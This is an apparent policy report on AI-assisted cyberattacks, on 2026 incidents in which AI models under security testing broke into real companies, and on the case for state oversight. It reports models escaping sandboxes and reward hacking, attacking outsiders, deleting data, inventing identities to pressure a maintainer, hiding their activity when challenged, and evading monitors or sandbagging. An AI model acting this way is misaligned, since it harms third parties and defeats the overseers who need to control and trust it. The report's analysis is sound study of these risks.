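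American and other European agencies have described the same pattern. On 30 November CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI hacking frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) summarises its view that the frameworks increase the speed of attacks and the number of victims, but do not change the techniques. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. Security agencies share information, so their conclusions are not fully independent, and CISA published no incident details that outsiders could use to check its conclusion.

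The NCSC's finding seems to contradict journalists' reports from weeks earlier. In September, Martin found no surge in attacks to match the surge in patches, and on 3 November his article *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation.

Both can be true because counts of exploited flaws cover only entries in the public catalogue, and an unchanged password like the one at Harrow has no entry there. Attacks of the kind the NCSC describes could therefore become more common without affecting those counts, which are also the main evidence on whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Investigators also learn of many attacks late, so a rise that began in September might not be visible until November.

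AI-assisted attacks could also increase without raising the total number of attacks, if hackers who would have attacked anyway are switching to AI tools. The NCSC gave no figures, so its statement can't rule this out. Some evidence points to a heavier total burden. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain* (2026) cites a November NBC News report that response firms had turned away some organisations seeking emergency help after a breach. That could reflect a few busy weeks rather than a lasting change.

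### Why observed harm trails the tests

The best models can take over a hardened test network without help, but the attacks governments have described mostly exploit forgotten passwords and missing updates. This difference has several explanations, which have different implications for policy.

**Safeguards.** A criminal would have to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests. The NCSC found attackers using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. This may be because safeguards make the best models inconvenient to misuse, though low prices would also explain it. Resellers can also make closing accounts less effective as a safeguard, because the developer may see only the reseller and not the person behind the request.

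**Adoption.** A capable model is of little use to most criminals until someone builds it into ready-made software. The espionage group of 2025 built its own, which few others could have done. Artex came out in July, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September, only about two months later. CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous within a year, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). If that's right, slow adoption will soon explain less of the gap.

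**Detection and attribution.** Investigators learned about the two best-documented campaigns through unusual luck or access. In one, Anthropic could read the attackers' requests because they used its servers. In the other, CrowdStrike obtained records of the agents' work because the computer controlling them sometimes left its files exposed. A more careful group using a downloaded model would leave investigators neither kind of evidence. Its victims would see familiar tools, perhaps working unusually fast, and might not realise that AI was involved.

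The known cases are likely to be the clumsier ones, because those are easier to detect. The NCSC says that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but it can only judge the attacks that someone detected. Amazon executives told a reporter that attackers using these tools can blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces (*Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026)). Attacks can also be wrongly attributed to AI agents. Investigators may mistake any fast, automated attack for an agent's work, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame advanced AI than to admit leaving a default password in place.

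Attackers have no reason to buy a zero-day when a known flaw will work. The NCSC's annual report found that even state-linked hackers often used vulnerabilities that already had patches. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on work for more than 625,000 customers, found that AI was speeding up familiar operations but found limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack.

This last explanation probably accounts for most of the gap in sophistication, because it fits what nearly every investigator has described. But if companies such as Harrow fix their passwords and install their updates, attackers will have more reason to use the advanced skills that models already show in tests, so a lack of sophisticated attacks is weak evidence that models couldn't carry them out.

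### Human direction, and mostly cheaper models

| Case | Source of the account | Human role | AI involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, September 2025 | Anthropic | Chose targets and approved the main steps | Claude | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Government and company targets, October 2026 | CrowdStrike | Directed the agents | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Nine confirmed intrusions |
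| European Commission, October 2026 | The Commission and Politico | Not disclosed | Artex, model not disclosed | Staff services disrupted for over ten days |

The two espionage campaigns count as execution under human direction, because agents did most of the work but a person chose the victims and could change or stop the attack. Too little is public to grade the Commission case. None of the three is a confirmed case of an agent carrying out an attack when given only a goal. The clearest examples of models entering real systems without human direction come from developers' own security tests, where no one intended an attack.

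Humans do so little of the work in these attacks that whether an attack is fully autonomous may matter less to victims than to people who classify attacks. Keeping a person involved also helps the attackers, because that person can correct an agent that has misunderstood its results.

In 2025, the attackers used a closed frontier model, and its developer caught them and closed their accounts. In October 2026, however, CrowdStrike found a group relying mainly on DeepSeek, an open model that attackers can download and run without an account that a developer could close. The NCSC's description of cheap open models suggests that many other attackers also rely on them.

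Cheaper models can still be dangerous. If AISI is right that open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, the best open-weight models of October 2026 could attack networks about as well as the best closed models of spring 2026, two of which had completed The Last Ones. Attackers who avoid the newest models would then give up only a few months of progress.

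## Break-ins by AI models during their own security tests

In 2026, AI models taking hacking tests broke into real organisations, though nobody had meant them to attack anyone outside the test. Testers usually run a model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and switch off its safeguards, as AISI did on Zero Energy. If the sandbox fails, a model told to break into something can reach the internet with no safeguards to stop it.

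### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working exploit. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that did most of the damage and that OpenAI never intended to release. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could fetch software through an internal service. OpenAI explains in its technical report that they got out through previously unknown flaws in this service.

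Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the test. Between 10 and 13 July they broke in, using login details that users had left exposed and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 server processes, copied four private collections of code and read a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services and used two of these accounts to relay traffic or store data.

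Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its models' part in the attack only on 20 July, after investigators followed up an alert about strange activity in its own network and found Hugging Face login details that the agents had collected. It told the public on 21 July.

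OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, until they had a working message board. Late that month, an internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the internal service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrative control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI admits that the people in charge of incident response had not understood how important the message board was.

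All these warnings came before the main break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had access to the company's records but let the tests go on. An outside inspector with the same access might have acted on the warnings, but only if the inspector had understood the records better than the company did.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs, and had turned up three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

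The tests were capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, the testing company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

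Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, put a harmful software package in the public repository where most programmers get Python code. It needed an account to upload the package, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number to register with. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to enter the company's database.

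An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic's first search had missed some records. In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It disclosed this fourth incident on 9 September.

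### Four companies, one contractor

Meta and Google had similar accidents in tests by the same contractor. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report by The Information that Meta's model had changed the internal systems of an unnamed company. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement to CNN, its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company promised a full account after its investigation (Fortune, 2026).

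Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a security test. It was looking for information held by a fictional company with the same name as a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords until one worked in one case and found login details in public code in the other two. Google says that the model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems. Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google reported no damage and did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers want.

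Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the break-ins mainly to one test, in which the company invented a name for the target, failed to notice that a real website used it, and left internet access on. The paper estimates that models did this in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The cases were hard to spot because they were so rare and because the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when it goes as planned.

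Irregular gave no total number of incidents, arguing that the public disclosures all referred to the same underlying issue and were not materially separate. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as objecting that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly before it published, but Google had not yet commented. An Irregular spokesperson later said that the "relevant labs" had known since late July.

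### The government tester's incident

AISI also had an incident while OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating theirs. It was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, according to its *Incident Report*. Its instructions did not specify what the agents were forbidden to do online.

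Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to plant harmful code in a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people and used these identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the model in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

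AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July. The institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. It briefed the NCSC the same day, according to Pinsent Masons, and published its account on 4 August.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten runs involved unauthorised actions, so Mythos 5 must have taken them in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. By contrast, Anthropic's July review found six bad runs in 141,006, or one in about 23,500, across several models. The nine runs at AISI were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents reused. AISI had also opened the connection on purpose, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Even so, a low average rate offers little reassurance,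 because a model that almost never attacks outsiders across all its tests may do so often in one badly designed test.

### Human error, mistaken belief or recklessness

At first, both Irregular and Anthropic blamed the break-ins mainly on mistakes in setting up the tests. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, similarly argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had failed at containment. If the sandboxes had been sealed as intended, the Claude models could not have reached their victims. But an open connection only makes an attack possible. Setup mistakes also explain less in the cases of OpenAI and AISI, because OpenAI's agents got through a barrier by finding new flaws in it and AISI had connected its agents deliberately.

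Another explanation is that the models thought everything they saw was part of the exercise. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, and designers try to make these exercises look real. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind, largely because of experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers edited the evidence in the recorded attack and restarted the model from points partway through. With clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the attack to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding work, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.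 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was a permitted target. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A clear statement of what was off limits might therefore have prevented the most damaging of the four incidents, but would have been less reliable against Mythos 5.

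Anthropic now judges that the behaviour was misaligned in two ways, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Recklessness here means a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

The finding of no concealment covers only Anthropic's own four incidents, in which nobody challenged the model while it worked. At AISI, the same model, Mythos 5, disguised its earlier activity when someone challenged it. Anthropic also found that the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The four incidents are therefore weak evidence that the model would be open with someone who challenged it.

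Impossible or broken tasks played a part in most of these cases. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its agents were reward hacking, meaning earning a good score without doing the task as intended. At Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to real targets after failing to reach the simulated ones. AISI's faulty prompt had a similar effect, though some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

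Training probably contributes to recklessness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic had removed many such exercises from its real training but admits that it missed some. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the actual break-ins.

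Google takes a more favourable view of Gemini partly because the model stopped. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the attack, it carried on in most cases. Without similar experiments on Gemini, there is no way to tell whether it would reliably stop.

Better training seems to help. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so 30% is a poor estimate of how often they would attack a real company.

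### Simulations of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September, AISI reported on simulations that tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar to what Mythos 5 had done. According to Gooding, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models generated the result of every command, so nothing Astra did could reach a real network. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attack the open-source projects that other people's software depends on without being asked.

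Astra attacked simulated projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did, according to AISI. As with Anthropic's simulations, the model may have treated the test as a simulation, so the result does not show how often it would attack real projects. The comparison with earlier models is more useful, unless Astra was better at detecting the simulation.

A model can become more skilled without becoming more careful. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so securely isolating its sandbox matters more. If Astra is also more inclined to attack outsiders when a task goes badly, isolation matters more still.

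### Accidents before release

A government review before release would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. Even for models intended for release, such a review would come too late to prevent harm during development. Reviews could also increase the risk, because they require more tests of models without safeguards.

Any review scheme would therefore need rules for the tests themselves. Rules that Anthropic asked its outside testers to adopt in August could serve as a starting point. They require testers to keep the internet off by default, confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and make sure that the task can be solved. Testers must also tell the model what is off limits and monitor its work as it happens. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously relied largely on a single layer of defence,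 the set-up of the sandbox.

Outsiders depended mainly on the companies and on journalists to learn what had happened.

| Case | Attack | Operator found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | By 5 August |
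| Google | May | Late July at the latest | 18 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Google took at least seven weeks to go public after learning of its incidents, while OpenAI took one day. OpenAI had little choice, because a victim was already investigating. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* suggests that such disclosures may be partly marketing, because they advertise how capable a model is. Marketing may have influenced how the companies described their incidents, but it is a poor explanation for the Meta and Google cases, which came out through the press.

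OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's search, which in turn led Irregular to its faulty test, which had affected other companies too. One public report thus uncovered accidents that had gone unnoticed for months, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. A duty to report would not have been enough for the January incident, because Anthropic did not know about it until August, so developers would also have to search their records. The details of such a law also matter. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July cites the Hugging Face attack but exempts structured testing from its reporting duty.

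The same contractor worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so a single faulty test could cause accidents at several competing companies. A law that applied only to developers might not cover the contractor that built the test.

AISI's incident suggests that testing can be unsafe even when the state does it. A week earlier, the institute had reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, yet it ran this test with an open connection and no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. Its disclosure was better than most because it named the models, counted the runs and published within a week. AISI also planned to have METR review the incident independently. A government that required such reviews of companies would have good reason to require them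 of its own testers.

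## The argument from hacking ability to state oversight

Evidence that frontier models can hack is not enough to justify state oversight of the companies that build them. Free hacking tools such as Artex have helped criminals too, and few people propose that officials review each one before its author publishes it. Anyone who wants oversight of frontier models also has to explain why the state should act on developers, rather than on hackers or the owners of poorly secured networks, and why developers can't manage the danger themselves.

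### The 2023 case for regulation

The case took much of its present form in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues about general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety. Their four examples of dangerous abilities were hacking, designing biological or chemical weapons, spreading disinformation and evading human control. They did not think the models of 2023 had such abilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

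Their argument rests on three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear without anyone, including the developer, noticing. Second, users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Third, if regulators supervise AI only in sensitive places such as power stations, they will miss a general-purpose model that turns out to be good at attacking power stations.

Developers also can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once the public has it. People find ways around safeguards, and whether a request is harmful often depends on facts unavailable to the model.

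The last problem is that models spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. People can also copy, steal or leak a model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for copies of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to start with the developer, before release and in some cases during training. They wanted governments to help set safety standards, require developers to report on their models, and enforce compliance. They reserved licensing for the most dangerous activities, where other measures seemed inadequate. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it would probably not be enough.

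The evidence on hacking since then supports the points about misuse and spread. A Chinese state-sponsored group used deception to get past Claude's safeguards in 2025, and another group later used a DeepSeek model to attack governments. The claim about unexpected abilities is more contested. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. In his June testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that the hacking ability of the latest models followed a long trend and "should not have come as a surprise". Researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Most leading models reached about 80%, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93%.

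That test is a poor way to detect a sudden jump, because no model can score above 100%. AISI's measurements of hacking, which were less limited by a maximum score, put Mythos Preview well above the trend. Officials could have predicted that models would get better at hacking, but not when one would first take over a simulated company network. They would still need to test each new model, and that need is enough to support the argument of Anderljung and colleagues.

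The paper also proposed that licences might have to cover development as well as release, partly because a company might never intend to release some of its models widely. This problem became important in 2026, because the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not intended for wide release.

### Four grounds for oversight

If a criminal uses a frontier model to steal Harrow Freight's customer records, Harrow and its customers bear the loss, while the developer has already collected its fee. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality, and a company that ignores it will spend too little on safeguards. Meserole expects especially severe effects on small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers used to ignore because attacking them wasn't worth the effort. These operators also have little money to protect themselves.

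Harm to third parties is a reason for the state to act, but not necessarily to examine models. A law that made developers pay for the damage would also give them a reason to be careful. However, a victim would have to find out which model the attacker used, which investigators often can't do, and prove that the developer was at fault. The damage from a large attack could also be more than the developer could pay for.

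A second reason for state oversight is that developers know more about their models than anyone else. They have the training records, versions without safeguards, and logs of what customers do. For example, an official who had seen only Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra would not have known that the model could break out of a hardened browser.

This is a strong argument for making developers share what they know, but a weaker one for letting officials approve or block models, because officials know less about a model than its developer does. To know as much, they would need their own experts and deep access to the model.

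Release is also hard to undo. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recover data that criminals have already stolen with the model's help, or recall copies of a downloadable model. Even if the model never leaves the developer's servers, another company can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole warns that the new model gains abilities without the safeguards. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) joined the FBI and CISA in accusing China-based AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

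Fines are a poor remedy for harm that nobody can reverse, so the risk of such harm is a reason to check models before release. This reason is strongest for downloadable models, because the developer of a hosted model such as Astra can still tighten its safeguards if it discovers a problem in time.

The remaining reason for state oversight is that intelligence agencies have information that companies lack. OpenAI can find out whether Astra can attack a particular industrial controller. It is less likely to know whether a hostile state is trying to attack that controller or has already entered the networks that use it. An agency with this information could tell a developer which abilities need the strongest safeguards.

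Companies also know things that agencies don't. The fullest public accounts of attacks by AI agents, for example, come from Anthropic and CrowdStrike. Meserole therefore wants to strengthen the voluntary channels between developers and government instead of creating new institutions. He also asks for clear guidance on what companies may share with one another under antitrust and export law.

Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it may want to use a zero-day that a model discovers during a review, which it can do only while the flaw is unpatched. This is a reason for agencies to advise a civilian reviewer without controlling the review.

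### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

These reasons for oversight matter less if developers already manage the danger well. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the most detailed public example of a company deciding for itself whether a model with advanced hacking ability is safe to release.

The company follows its own Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The framework defines levels of dangerous ability and requires stronger safeguards at each. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

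- It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

Only the second condition describes an autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI's published evidence on hardened targets concerned exploits for a browser and an operating system, so it fits the first condition better. Words such as "many" and "hardened" also leave the company considerable room for judgement.

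On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The company also promised to work with government agencies on testing the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. The administration was still working out its process for evaluating models, and companies did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

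OpenAI's precautions took considerable time and computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to accidents than that it acts before they happen.

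On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, but judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release under the company's own framework. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking functions. The public version differs from theirs largely in its safeguards, so the public is protected only as long as those safeguards work. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) nevertheless describes the public version as lacking the part that led to Astra's rating.

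OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters and avoid losing their account. The refusal rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the release was safe, and the whole system would be much harder for outsiders to test.

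OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. This makes the decision to release it look less secure, because monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. It could also deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing. A government reviewer might conclude from a low score that a model hiding its abilities was harmless. However, OpenAI saw Astra evade the monitors mainly when told to, and found that it respected security rules more often than Sol did.

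Other evidence on that last point is mixed. In an OpenAI simulation based on the Hugging Face case, with production safeguards switched off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its system card that the absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra had attacked simulated open-source projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two simulations were different, so both results could be right, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's account at launch would have had too favourable a picture.

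OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the most important tests and judged its own safeguards, and nobody outside the company had to agree with its decisions. It also stood to profit from the release. Supporters of self-governance can point out that OpenAI still delayed a valuable product, spent heavily on safeguards and published unflattering results. But on 18 August, while Astra was still under assessment, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to reflect future models. The revision may well improve the framework, but a company that can change its own rules at any time can also drop them when it no longer wants to follow them.

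The companies also define their categories differently, so the labels don't show which company's model is more dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations on the day OpenAI called Astra Critical, and Mythos 5.1 was in a lower category.

### Anthropic's restraint and its abandoned promise

Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and shared it only through Project Glasswing, giving up the income from wider sales. The decision is good evidence that a developer may restrict a dangerous model even when neither its rivals nor the law prevent it from selling the model.

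It also left a private company to choose whose software would be protected first. A company like Harrow could only hope that its suppliers were on the list. Anthropic also decided when to relax the restriction. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, and an executive told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

In February 2026, two months before it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. It removed a promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. Its reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful developers carried on.

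The reason is plausible, but it is also an argument for government rules. If Anthropic can't pause unless its competitors do, a law that applied to all of them would remove the difficulty. The law would also have to reach developers abroad, or the same problem would arise between countries. Anthropic seems to have accepted this reasoning, since in June it called for a global pause in AI development.

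Withholding Mythos Preview does not show that Anthropic would still pause training if it had to. A company loses some sales by restricting a finished model, but it could lose its place among the leading developers by pausing training. A pause is therefore a much harder test of its willingness to be careful.

### Objections to oversight

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to *News OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026* (2026). A company that calls its model too dangerous for the public is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Officials who accept such announcements without checking them could base laws on marketing claims. On 30 April, however, OpenAI announced similar restrictions on its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and required applicants to submit their credentials.

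AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs to Firefox have since confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Altman's objection is a good reason not to regulate based on company announcements alone. It is also a reason for the government to do its own tests, since a company that gains from exaggeration can't be the only source of evidence.

Another objection is that rules protect large companies from new competitors. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents. Some suspicion of their proposal is reasonable, because eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, though the paper notes that authorship did not imply endorsement by their employers.

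OpenAI's precautions suggest that rules with high fixed costs would hurt small developers most. The cost of monitoring depends on the amount of work monitored, so a small company would pay proportionally about as much as a large one. But responding to an alert within 30 minutes at any hour means keeping a specialist on duty all week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each. That expense would be minor for OpenAI but significant for a start-up with 20 employees. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. Legislators could also limit the heaviest duties to the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train.

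Breaking into Harrow's network is already a crime, whatever tool the hacker uses, so some people may ask why new rules are necessary. Anderljung and colleagues think existing laws should already cover most cases in which somebody deliberately builds a narrow AI model to cause harm, because the maker's intention makes it easier to hold him responsible. That reasoning doesn't apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, who has no such intention.

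Criminal law also depends on finding and arresting the offender. The threat of arrest may deter an unskilled hacker who lives in the same country as his victim, but it will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Criminal law is even less suited to accidents, because computer-crime offences generally require someone to have intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

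The security agencies provide the best support for spending money on networks instead of on supervising AI companies, though they do not offer it as an objection to oversight. In November the UK's NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment in resilience. Martin reported that Richard Horne, its chief executive, said the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, not from new methods of attack. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, also recommends effective security controls as the best defence. Repairing a network makes it safer against every attacker, including those who use models that Western regulators cannot reach.

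But the money saved by cutting oversight would pay for little security. If the British government closed AISI and divided its £66 million a year among 100,000 companies, each would get £660. Harrow could not replace its old warehouse controller for that. Oversight would also still be necessary if networks were better defended, because updates don't protect against zero-days. Oversight may take more from network security by using scarce experts than by using money, since the people who can test a frontier model's hacking ability could also be securing hospitals.

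If a review delays defenders' access to a frontier model, flaws that the model could have found stay open for longer. Paul Chichester of the NCSC said that frontier models were finding vulnerabilities before attackers did, including flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* quotes him calling this "one of the real positives". OpenAI acknowledged that its own limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

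A delay also gains less time if other developers are close behind. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Mythos belongs to a class of systems that will probably spread and can't be contained as a single model. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a Chinese company, 360 Digital Security Group, which has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities.

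Staged access reduces the harm from delay, because trusted defenders can start work while the public waits. Starting a review early also shortens the delay. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. A government review of up to 30 days, the limit in the American order of June 2026, would have added only a few days if it had started on 7 August, but could have more than doubled the wait if it had started when OpenAI finished. Officials can only start early if the developer tells them early.

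### The same evidence, different policies

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six security agencies from the Five Eyes countries warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) mainly asks business leaders to protect their own organisations by exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing updates faster, dealing with unsupported equipment, tightening access and rehearsing for a breach. It also calls for secure-by-design products and urges defenders to use AI. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the statement's call to Canadian organisations. Supporters of oversight could easily cite the Five Eyes warning, but the statement does not propose that AI developers report to governments or submit models for review.

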